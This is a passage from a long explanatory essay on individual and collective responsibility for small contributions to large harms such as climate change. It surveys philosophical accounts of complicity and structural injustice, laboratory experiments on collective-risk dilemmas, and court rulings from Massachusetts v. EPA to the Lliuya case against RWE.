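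Some people would rather ignore very small probabilities. Bressler estimates that burning 1.9 million litres of petrol causes one death, so each litre has roughly a one in 1.9 million chance of causing one. A driver who disregards any risk below one in a million can disregard every litre she buys. If all drivers did the same, one person would still die for every 1.9 million litres they burned, even though no driver had counted the risk.

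### Harms without a unit

These replies to the inefficacy objection rely on extensive measurements that nobody has for many other additive harms. Calculating the expected harm of a drive requires its emissions in tonnes and estimates of how much warming each tonne causes and how much harm that warming does. Estimating replacement requires figures for supply and demand.

Kahn's examples of aggregative harm include gentrification, excessive financial risk and microaggressions, the small slights that some people repeatedly face because of their race or sex. Unlike tonnes of CO2, slights are not interchangeable, because how much one hurts depends on who says it, to whom, and what else has happened to that person that day. Barnett's staircase still gives some reason to think that a single slight can hurt even when nobody notices the difference. But slights have no common unit, so we can't divide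 a total harm among them or tell whether one more does a little harm, a lot, or none.

A lack of figures for the harm a contribution does is not proof that it does none, but in some of these cases the objection is strong. Banks hold reserves to absorb losses, and regulators publish the size of those reserves. When reserves are ample, a banker who makes one more risky loan may know, as Richard's customers do, that the banking system is far from collapse. With gentrification, replacement is the stronger excuse, because a district has a nearly fixed number of flats. If one affluent newcomer turns a flat down, another will probably take it at almost the same rent.

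## Philosophical argument: who is responsible when nobody meant harm

A driver can roughly estimate the harm from a litre of petrol she burns. But when a farmer loses a harvest to extreme heat, the cause is more than two centuries of other people's driving, heating and smelting, and the driver's share of that is tiny. Kahn calls this a deficit of responsibility. People caused the harm, and at least the later ones could have foreseen and avoided it, but nobody is answerable for all of it.

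The farmer has nobody to blame for the full loss already suffered. If none of the separate acts was wrong, nobody has a duty to act differently next year either, and the harm continues. Kahn considers the second problem worse. Most people believe that the farmer has a right to protection from foreseeable harm, and also that nobody who drove to work broke a duty. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a right protects nobody unless somebody has a duty to respect it.

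Blame for a harm and the duty to put it right can fall on different people. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Miller between moral responsibility, which makes a person liable to blame, and remedial responsibility, which is a duty to put a bad situation right. Someone who promises to pay for anything a friend breaks takes on remedial responsibility without having broken anything.

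### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crewman noticeably changed the number of dead. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, none of the crewmen is accountable. Kutz argues instead for what he calls the Complicity Principle, that anyone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for the harm the group does, whatever difference they made. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that a Dresden bomber owes things that somebody at home in Iowa did not, such as regret, remembrance and perhaps support for peace with post-war Germany.

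Polluters have no joint plan. In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz calls pollution an "unstructured collective harm" and accepts that his principle does not directly apply to it. He offers two weaker grounds for holding polluters accountable. First, drivers take part in a shared way of life, since they depend on cheap fuel and public roads and their own choices help keep these in place. Second, people's choices show their character. Someone who shrugs off a harm because her share makes no difference gives others reason to suspect she would do the same if her share did make a difference.

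Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, applies this to climate change and concludes that every adult who knowingly lives a high-emission life is complicit, which is about a billion people. Lawford-Smith has objected, in a discussion of sweatshops, that shoppers don't intend to take part in a collective failure. Hormio replies that they need only intend to live as consumers and that the harm is a foreseeable result. The reply works, but it makes complicity so broad that calling someone complicit reveals little about how badly they have behaved. Hormio accepts that in some cases complicity may call for no more than regret. Lawson (2013) proposes a simpler test: knowingly taking part in a collective harm is enough for blame. The test covers a commuter who has heard of climate change but not one who hasn't.

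### Responsibility without blame

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, mostly avoids assigning blame. Her example is sweatshop clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and between a shopper and a seamstress there could be an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several small factories. A factory owner who pays too little may be close to bankruptcy, and the exporter who presses him for low prices is under pressure too. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules and together expose large groups to domination or deprivation while others gain.

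The usual way to assign responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to find the person who caused the harm by acting voluntarily and knowingly. She still applies this model to managers who have workers beaten and to states that fail to enforce their own labour laws. But the model treats harm as a departure from normal conditions. In the clothing trade the normal conditions are themselves harmful, and when one bad factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

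Young therefore adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting with others. People with more power over the process have more responsibility. The seamstresses have some too, because they know the factories and have the strongest interest in changing them.

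Young also has a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a system like this they can always find someone who also contributed.

In the foreword to Young's later book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who neglect a duty to act in the future become blameworthy as time passes. If a commuter ought to help change the transport system and does nothing for ten years, she is at fault for those ten years. This seems right, and it is compatible with Young's model, since the commuter is at fault for failing to help, not for driving. Young's essay leaves open the harder problem of how much anyone should do about each of the many unjust processes they take part in.

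### Kahn's two duties

Kahn thinks governments are best placed to prevent additive harm. They can divide the burden more finely than a moral rule can. They also get more people to comply, some out of respect for the law, some from fear of penalties, and some because they can expect others to comply too. Where several rules would work, a government can choose the one everybody follows.

But governments have not stopped climate change or overfishing, partly because no government has authority over the whole world. Since governments depend on people to create and maintain them, Kahn concludes that individuals have a duty to "collectivize", or work with others to build or reform institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. Depending on the country, this could mean joining a party, protesting or founding a new organisation. The duty is to take steps and respond to the steps others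 take, so nobody is at fault merely because the effort failed. Kahn admits that governments with coercive power have committed great crimes, and wants any new institution to be accountable and limited.

Such bodies take time to build. When serious harm is close, Kahn adds a duty of restraint, which is to avoid acts likely to help cause the harm as long as enough restraint could still prevent it.

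Kahn arrives at this rule by comparing it with two others. A ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds up to harm would be far too strict, since no affluent person could ever move to a working-class district. A rule based on Parfit's work is much less demanding, because it requires restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm by holding back. Kahn rejects it because it fails as soon as one member of that group disobeys. Her preferred rule, based on Nefsky's work, is that everyone whose acts could help cause the harm should hold back while the outcome is still open. It lets a walker cross a fragile wilderness if the walker knows that few others will.

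In the earlier example, 15,000 of damage occurs when the 700th of 1,000 people acts, so at least 301 people must abstain to prevent it. Under the Parfit rule, only 301 people have a duty to abstain, and if one of them acts along with the 699 others, all the damage follows. Under the Nefsky rule, all 1,000 have the duty, and the damage is avoided even if 699 of them ignore it.

The advantage is smaller in the case of Kahn's lake, with its groups of twenty, thirty and forty polluters. Under the Parfit rule, only the twenty have to stop. If each person obeys with a probability of 95%, the chance that all twenty do is about 36%. When all ninety have the duty, the gas fails to form if everyone in any one group obeys, but the chance of that is still only about 56%. Kahn's other objection, about fairness, matters more here. The Parfit rule puts the whole burden on twenty people, and under it the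 seventy others did nothing wrong, although they acted in much the same way.

Under Kahn's rule, more people lose more of their freedom. To limit this, she allows exceptions for people with a strong need. For example, a city might ban petrol and diesel cars from its centre to protect people with asthma but exempt disabled drivers. A family with no other way to heat its house would presumably qualify for an exception too.

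For CO2, the case for asking everyone to emit less is simpler, because each tonne adds to the warming. Even if most people ignore this duty, those who follow it prevent some harm.

| Account | Commuter | Oil company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Weakly complicit, through a way of life she shares | Managers and staff complicit in what the company does as a joint project | Officials complicit in its policies, and citizens to a lesser degree |
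| Young | Not to blame for driving, but should join others in changing the system | To blame for deceiving people, and has a large responsibility for change because of its power | Has perhaps the largest responsibility, because it makes the rules |
| Kahn | Should help build bodies that can cut emissions, and drive less in the meantime | Its managers and staff have the same two duties as other people | The body best able to prevent the harm, which citizens must create, reform and monitor |

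### Political action or private restraint

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people should press their government to forbid wasteful driving but may go on driving for fun until it does. *Responsibility in the Commons* (Vogel, 2015) uses the catalytic converter, a device that cleans car exhaust, to explain the reasoning behind this kind of view. A driver who fits one alone pays for it and breathes the same dirty air as before. The sacrifice makes sense only if there is a guarantee that everybody will make it, so the ecologist Garrett Hardin called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

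Godoy (2017), in *What's the Harm in Climate Change?*, objects that the argument for excusing individuals excuses governments too. In its 2014 assessment of the Keystone XL pipeline, which was to bring Canadian oil to American refineries, the US State Department concluded that approving or rejecting any one such project was unlikely to have much effect on oil extraction. Universities have defended their shares in fossil fuel companies by saying their holdings are too small to matter.

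The comparison is imperfect for large countries. The United States emits about an eighth of the world's fossil CO2, and Erickson and Lazarus's estimate of 0.6 extra barrels burned for each barrel from the pipeline contradicts the State Department. But most countries emit less than 1% of the total, and their governments can make almost the same excuse as the commuter.

Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to private restraint also applies to political action, since one letter to a legislator hardly ever changes a law. If the letter is worth writing because it has a small chance of a large effect, then driving less is worth considering for the same reason.

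In *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, Placani (2024) argues that people's first duty is to stop contributing to the harm. She imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. Without their knowledge, the straps are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Once they find out, they should let go, and it would be odd to say that their main duty was to organise a campaign. The example is persuasive partly because letting go of a strap is so easy. A commuter in a town without buses would give up much more by not driving, and Placani limits the duty to emissions that a person can avoid without unreasonable sacrifice.

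Kahn's view that people have a duty both to act politically and to cut their own emissions answers these objections better than choosing one or the other. A law can change what millions of people do, so political action probably achieves more per person. But CO2 released while people wait for the law stays in the air, and driving less seldom prevents anyone from campaigning.

### When ignorance stops being an excuse

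Many philosophers hold that people who could not have known about a harm should not have to pay for it. Rudolf Schüssler, whom Butt quotes, says that charging people for harm they did unknowingly "comes close to primitive and/or totalitarian practices of clan liability". Writers have proposed dates from 1840 to 1995 for when ignorance about climate change stopped being excusable, and most choose 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

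No single date suits every actor. Exxon's scientists were projecting warming in the 1970s, so 1990 is far too late a date for the company. The American government had its scientists' warning by 1965, although it was less certain than later ones. By 1990 no government could plead ignorance. But Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that individuals, even highly educated ones with easy access to the research, may have been excusably ignorant since then. This is convincing for the 40% of adults who had never heard of climate change in 2007 and 2008. It is harder to accept for a commuter who has heard many warnings and chosen not to look into them.

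Hormio argues that institutions have a greater duty than individuals to know about climate change, because they can process far more information. She adds that companies took on extra duties to cut emissions and compensate victims when they spread misleading claims. If a driver believed such a claim, part of the blame for her emissions passes to the company that misled her.

Butt does not dispute that past emitters were ignorant, but he argues that their ignorance matters only if knowledge would have changed what they did. If they would almost certainly have carried on anyway, the people connected to them today can still owe something for the damage. Nobody can be certain how a Victorian mill owner would have reacted to a warning about the climate, but owners who could see the smoke harming their neighbours kept burning coal.

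The test also requires that burning the coal would have been wrong if people had known about the harm. That is plausible for a manufacturer who, if Malm is right, had cheaper water power available. But a weaver with no other way to heat a room would have been right to burn coal even if she had known. Butt's argument therefore covers some early emissions and not others, and nobody has separate totals for the two kinds.

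### Good intentions and large benefits

Sinnott-Armstrong imagines five people pushing a car off a cliff with somebody locked inside. Three could have done it alone, but the other two are also guilty because they meant to do harm. A person out for a Sunday drive, by contrast, doesn't mean to harm anybody.

Intentions affect blame, and few people would judge a driver as harshly as a torturer. But meaning no harm is not a complete defence. People blame a drunk driver, who also means no harm, for taking a risk he knew about. A commuter who knows that burning fuel contributes to harm is not acting out of malice, but she may be careless, depending on what she gains from the trip and what alternatives she has.

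Large benefits are a better defence. At $230 a tonne, the Kazakh household's 10 tonnes of CO2 do about $2,300 of damage each winter, but the family would otherwise freeze, so nobody could reasonably blame them. A good enough reason can remove the blame for a harm without removing the duty to compensate for it. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978), a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He does the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the furniture.

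The debt matters because the people who gain from fossil fuels are often not the ones who suffer. Meyer and Sanklecha, in *Climate Justice and Historical Emissions*, describe climate change as "doubly asymmetrical", since the industrialised countries did most to cause it and poorer countries will suffer most. Hormio cites estimates that absorbing the CO2 from the average American's consumption takes 6.06 standard hectares of land and sea, about 150 times the 0.04 needed for the average Eritrean.

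Some of the benefits did spread. Fertiliser feeds people in countries that have emitted little, and people born in 2100 will inherit some of the wealth and knowledge that fossil fuels helped to create. These benefits weaken the claims of future people in rich countries more than those of an Eritrean farmer. A comfortable commute in Ohio does not reduce her losses unless the commuter pays for some of them.

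### Who should pay for old emissions

Philosophers mostly discuss three ways of sharing the cost of climate change: charging those who caused it, those who benefited from the emissions, or those able to pay. These can assign the cost of a tonne of CO2 emitted by a Lancashire cotton mill in 1850 to different people.

| Who should pay | For the mill's tonne, this means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
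| Those who caused it | The mill owner, who is dead, or perhaps the British state, which still exists | Charges living people for what others did unknowingly |
| Those who benefited | Whoever now holds wealth that came from the mill, in Britain or elsewhere | The gains are hard to trace, and the mill may have done no wrong |
| Those able to pay | Rich people and countries today | Ignores who caused the damage |

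The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that emissions from before 1990 should not affect anyone's duties now, because most of the emitters are dead or were excusably ignorant. That would exclude about two fifths of industrial CO2, or about half of all human CO2 including forest clearing. It would help the countries that industrialised first, such as Britain, which has released between 4% and 5% of the world's fossil CO2 since 1750 but less than 2% of the world's total since 1990.

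Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, replies that innocent people can still owe something if they gained from a wrong. In his example, Andrew spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, because he wants to help Clare, who runs a rival café. Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café becomes just as popular because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. Clare and Dave are both innocent, but Clare seems to have a reason to help Betty that Dave lacks, because Andrew's plan succeeds if she keeps the extra money.

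Clare's case supports charging beneficiaries when somebody intended to do wrong. The mill owner did not intend to harm anybody through the climate. Duus-Otterstrom doubts that this difference defeats the argument, but the argument is less clear without intentional wrongdoing. He also accepts that most individual emissions may not be wrong, in which case his principle would not apply to them, and that the gains may be too hard to measure.

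The Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance* gives a case closer to fossil fuels. A householder pays someone to take away garden waste and does not know that he is dumping it down a neighbour's well. The institute suggests that her ignorance is an excuse, and it does excuse her from blame. But if she paid $100 less than proper disposal would have cost, and the neighbour now has no clean water, many people would think she should hand over the $100 when she finds out.

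Charging those able to pay avoids having to trace old gains or judge the dead. It works less well for recent emissions, because a rich country that cut its emissions early would pay as much as an equally rich one that did not. Butt notes that the principles can be combined. One reasonable combination is to charge emitters for what they released once they could have known the danger, and to charge the rich for the rest. For the older emissions, mostly the same countries would pay as if the beneficiaries were charged, since many of today's rich countries industrialised early, using coal.

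Excluding the old emissions altogether also distributes their burden, because it leaves the damage with the people it falls on. Butt points out that this means terrible hardship for some of the world's poorest people.

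## Controlled experiments: how people behave when harm is shared

Philosophers can argue about what a person with a tiny share in a large harm ought to do, but finding out what she will do takes evidence. Economists and psychologists have looked for it by running small versions of the problem with real money and, in one case, live mice.

### Missing a shared target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game that many later researchers adapted. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account held €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had not paid in, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it held less, they risked losing everything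 they had left, with a probability the researchers had told them in advance.

Paying €2 a round was a fair share, and it left a student with €20 if the others did the same.

| Chance of losing the rest if the group fails | Each student's average if all pay a fair share | Each student's average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
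| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, giving up made financial sense. At 90%, cooperating left the students five times better off than doing nothing, yet half the groups still failed. Most of those groups had paid in nearly enough, and their members usually lost the rest of their money as well. People clearly respond to the size of the risk, but with five successes in ten groups, the true success rate at 90% risk could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

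Later teams changed one feature of the game at a time. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and then gave the players unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money, sometimes twice as large. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) found the same pattern and also asked people what each player ought to pay. The contributions they called fair would not have reached the target. A group of well-meaning people can therefore fail even when all its members do what they think is their part.

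In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups of 3, 7 and 11 players had targets proportional to their size, and the larger groups met them less often. Letting players send each other simple messages about their mood and expectations helped groups of every size. But nobody knows how to extrapolate the effect of group size from 11 players to eight billion people, most of whom will never communicate with each other.

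In all these games the loss falls on the players themselves, within the hour. Milinski's team later moved the reward for success into the future. Players cooperated less when they had to wait some weeks for it, and even less when it went to future generations in the form of tree planting, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. In that last version, every group missed the target. Tree planting is a weak stand-in for a benefit to people not yet born. Still, the result suggests that people would cooperate less over a century than they do in games that pay out the same day.

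### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's students knew that they needed €120, but nobody knows how much CO2 it will take to make an ice sheet collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten and were told nothing about the climate.

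Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a larger sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. Where a number was uncertain, a spinning wheel picked it at the end, with every value in the range equally likely.

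| Chips needed | Loss per player | Chips the average group bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had chances of between 7% and 20%, and they lost too. In the first version, two groups failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

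The players' incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and everybody else buys 15. A player who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15, so she buys the fifteenth. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents. A chip that costs €1 therefore returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the ten players together, which is the same problem as in the example of the 1,000 people. A €1 chip repays its buyer only if the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty and found a similar threshold, below which cooperation succeeded and above which it failed.

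When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not know it, they proposed higher group targets and pledged slightly more, but about four in five bought less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to governments that agree on a climate goal and then promise too little to meet it.

Groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face only gradual damage, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

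Kagan's shopper has a reason to abstain because she doesn't know how many chickens others will buy, whereas the players in Magdeburg lost their reason to contribute when they didn't know the threshold. These results are consistent because the shopper counts the harm to every chicken, while the player counts only her own losses. Anyone who cared equally about all ten players would compare €1 with €2 and buy the chip. The collapse is therefore mostly evidence about self-interested actors, such as governments whose voters expect them to put their own country first, and weaker evidence about households that would gladly do their part. But the players were not wholly selfish. More than a third of those facing an uncertain threshold bought exactly ten chips, which cost them €1, earned them back 50 cents and gave the other nine players €4.50 in total.

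### When one choice decides nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people do harm more readily when their own choice may not be decisive. The 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, watched a video of gas killing four mice. Each then chose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice at stake were left over from animal research, and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them all, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

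About half of the participants decided alone, each about one mouse. The others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest chose, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took it. In the groups, 58.6% did, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice died. The participants who thought it least likely that the other seven would all refuse were the most likely to take the money.

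Participants had a good excuse, because refusing was unlikely to change the outcome. With 41.4% of people refusing, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%, so refusing saved, on average, about a sixtieth of a mouse. Most participants overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. The experiment shows that people act on the belief that their choice changes nothing. Commuters who believe this about their trips are likely to act on it too. In their case the belief is probably false, since on the best evidence the expected harm from a litre of petrol is close to an equal share of the total.

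In a second experiment, 481 people chose between taking €10 and having €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% took it. When people unexpectedly had to choose again, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone. In other groups, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. In these groups, 72.1% took the money, including nearly everyone who chose after the first taker, and only two of the 30 groups saved the donation.

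In both experiments, about 18% of the people who saw no chance that their choice would be decisive still refused the money.

The takers can hardly be called well-meaning, since they knew what they were doing and did it for €10. They are more like a person taking a holiday flight than the Kazakh family heating its house in January. No ethics committee would let a researcher put a benefit like the family's at stake.

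Social norms may limit people's use of the replacement argument as an excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested this in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. In the 2017 working paper on the same research, participants did not use the argument where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no such norm. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, cites conflicting evidence from another market experiment, in which people endorsed a norm against the trades but still broke it.

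Holzmann's own experiments used samples that matched the German population in age, gender, education and region. In one, run with Alexander Danzer, participants chose between a cheaper product and one that caused less CO2, such as a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 or a train for €110. The researchers carried out one choice for one participant in five. If that participant had picked the cheaper product, they received the difference in price. If they had picked the other, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by the difference in CO2.

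Some participants first read that the flight would leave anyway and that somebody else might take the seat. Others read that the seat might stay empty. Both messages led more people to choose the high-emission products and to think such choices were common and acceptable. The message about the empty seat had the larger effect. The message that somebody else might take the seat did not have a significantly larger effect than a neutral description of the situation.

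Whether the cheaper choices were selfish, as Holzmann calls them, depends on the product. At $230 of damage per tonne of CO2, choosing an organic cotton shirt saved 3.2 kilograms, worth about 74 cents, and the participant gave up €3 to do so. Choosing the train saved 156 kilograms, worth about $36, for €25. Judged by expected harm, only the traveller had a strong reason to choose the greener option.

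In a second experiment, Holzmann built replacement into the market. Either one buyer could purchase all the goods on sale, or a second buyer could purchase whatever the first left. Total purchases rose when there were two buyers, mainly because the second buyers bought what the first had left, not because the first buyers bought more in expectation of this. Support for a price on CO2 also fell by five percentage points if the revenue went to the state budget, but not if it went to the participants or to environmental projects. If this holds outside the experiment, people who feel replaceable are harder to recruit for the political action that Kahn asks of them.

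### When the cost falls on many people

In *One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017), one participant decided whether to provide a good that benefited either herself or another person and was paid for by a group of others, whose size varied. Many participants provided the good even when the group together lost far more than anybody gained. They did so whether or not they gained anything themselves, so selfishness cannot explain the results.

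*One, two, many* (2016), from Goethe University Frankfurt, found that up to two thirds of people were "insensitive to group size", giving a large group about the same weight as a small one. They cared about the people who bore the loss but did not multiply it by the number of people affected. This is the laboratory finding closest to well-meant additive harm. In the example of the 1,000 people, many decent people would apparently weigh their benefit of 10 against one person's loss of 0.015 rather than the total loss of 15.

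Customers who try to protect the climate seem to make a similar mistake. Rodemeier (2023), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, ran an experiment on 255,000 customers of a delivery service, who could pay a little extra to offset the emissions of their order. For some customers the company lowered the price, and for others it increased the amount of CO2 that the same payment would offset. The lower price led more people to buy, but the larger amount of CO2 made no difference. When the offer explained the effect more prominently, customers were willing to pay about €16 per tonne on average, less than a tenth of the central estimate of the damage. Because these were ordinary purchases, the result probably carries over to real life better than those of the laboratory games. It suggests that people who buy offsets are paying to do something good and give little thought to how much good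 it does.

### How people judge a small share

People often explain why it is wrong to skip voting or pick flowers in a park by asking, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether this reasoning guides people's moral judgments. Their participants read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. The lake can support fewer than three people using the hook, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John asks the others, who all say they won't use it, so he can use it without harming anybody.

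In one version, the others did not want to catch more fish, and 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use the hook. In the other, they would all have liked to use it but held back to protect the lake, and only 44% thought it acceptable for John to use it, although the consequences were the same. The researchers conclude that some people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to act this way. This also explains why nobody objects to someone becoming a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone became one, but few people want to.

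A further experiment removed the danger to the fish and kept everything else the same. Without the danger, 93% of people approved of the hook, compared with 51% with it. So people were not just copying the other fishermen's moral reservations.

Under Kahn's duty of restraint, John may use the hook, since he knows that too few others will use it for any harm to result. More than half the participants in the second version were stricter. But people differ a good deal. When the researchers asked each participant about several versions with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always approved of John's choice and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their minds depending on the number, mostly where it passed the point of danger.

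Levine and colleagues chose the lake, a threshold case, because no single act there does any harm. They think other kinds of reasoning can account for judgements about harms that simply add up, because each of those acts makes somebody worse off. That may be too optimistic about CO2, because hardly anyone can see the harm each act does.

Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans stories in which somebody acted alone or with two others. In one, a climber dies because of a faulty harness. Participants assigned less punishment to a person who had caused a death as part of a group than to one who had caused it alone, whether the death was intended or accidental. Members of a group that tried to kill and failed got no such reduction. The researchers infer that people see each member as having caused less of the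 outcome. In two further experiments, with 752 and 479 participants, the reduction was much smaller for offences without a victim, such as desecrating a grave.

Only the accidental deaths bear on well-meant harm, since nobody in those stories wished the climber ill. However, unlike drivers, the three friends acted together when they put the harness on. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* (2020) found no difference in how harshly people punished a group of three and a single offender. But when the researchers reexamined a game in which players contribute to a common fund, they found that people punished less as the number of non-contributors grew. The researchers suggest that people saw the three as a unit and the players as separate individuals. Drivers are also separate individuals, and there are more than a billion of them.

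## Court rulings: how judges treat a small share of a large harm

In an ordinary claim for damages, a judge asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. A driver who backs a van into a parked car pays for the dent because it would not exist otherwise. An oil company or a commuter can answer that the flood or heatwave would have happened without their emissions. If judges accept this answer from every emitter, none of them has to pay for the damage.

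In 2008 the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued 24 oil, power and coal companies for the cost of moving, because shrinking sea ice had left its shore open to storms. A federal judge dismissed the suit the next year. She reasoned in part that greenhouse gases from countless sources had mixed in the air over centuries, so the villagers could not trace the erosion to any particular company.

English judges faced a smaller version of the problem in *Thorpe v. Brumfitt* (1873), a dispute about a blocked passage. Lord Justice James imagined a hundred people who each leave a wheelbarrow on a path. One barrow may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred block the way, and he thought no owner could defend himself by saying that his barrow alone did no damage. Victorian courts treated mills that together polluted a river similarly.

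The usual remedy in those cases was an order to stop, which a judge can give without dividing damages among the contributors. Modern courts have also been more willing to count a small share of a harm when plaintiffs ask them to reduce future harm than when they ask for money.

### Does a small share count at all?

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a group of states and cities challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that regulation would achieve little because growing emissions in China and India would outweigh any American cut. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that governments rarely solve a large problem in one step, and that hardly any such decision could be challenged in court if small steps were exempt. Massachusetts was losing coastline, and the majority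 held that it could sue because regulation would slow the loss. American transport then emitted more than 6% of the world's CO2, which the majority called a meaningful contribution.

Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in dissent that new cars accounted for only a fraction of that 6%, and he thought any link between this fraction and a strip of Massachusetts beach was speculation. The agency made a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It argued, among other things, that ending all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate. Those vehicles emit roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which would warm the planet by about 0.05°C if it continued until 2100. Whether that is "material" depends on what one compares it with, and it is twice the warming linked to Chevron's emissions.

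The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019). It upheld an order that the government cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, when the government had planned a cut of about 20%. The state argued that its share made little difference, since the Netherlands produces less than half a percent of global emissions. The court held that each country is responsible for its own part, whatever the others do, and that "no reduction is negligible" because the remaining carbon budget is limited.

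That reasoning relies on temperature rising almost in proportion to total emissions. It would be much weaker for a harm that a small reduction might not change, as in Budolfson's example of paper T-shirts.

The European Court of Human Rights openly dropped the "but for" test in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case that an association of older Swiss women brought over the danger of heatwaves. The court required only that the measures Switzerland failed to take could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not proof that they would have prevented it. Judges who apply this standard consider risk, much as Kagan does when he multiplies a small chance by a large effect.

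In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous but non-binding opinion on what states owe each other over the climate. The judges treated breach and damage as separate questions, which the "but for" test combines. A state can break its duty to protect the climate, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels without due care, even if nobody proves that any damage followed. Another state can get compensation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss.

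The judges thought this link was harder to establish than it is for local pollution, though not impossible. They noted that scientists can work out each state's share of past and present emissions. They left it to whichever court hears an actual claim to decide how to turn a share into a sum of money. Researchers at the London School of Economics suggest that the opinion could guide French and Dutch judges on causation in cases against companies.

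### One company and one farmer

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as the glacier above it melted. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company with no plants in Peru, for 0.47% of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, or about €17,000. The percentage was RWE's estimated share of all industrial greenhouse gas emissions, later revised to 0.38%. That share is roughly 7 billion tonnes of CO2, enough to warm the planet by about 0.003°C.

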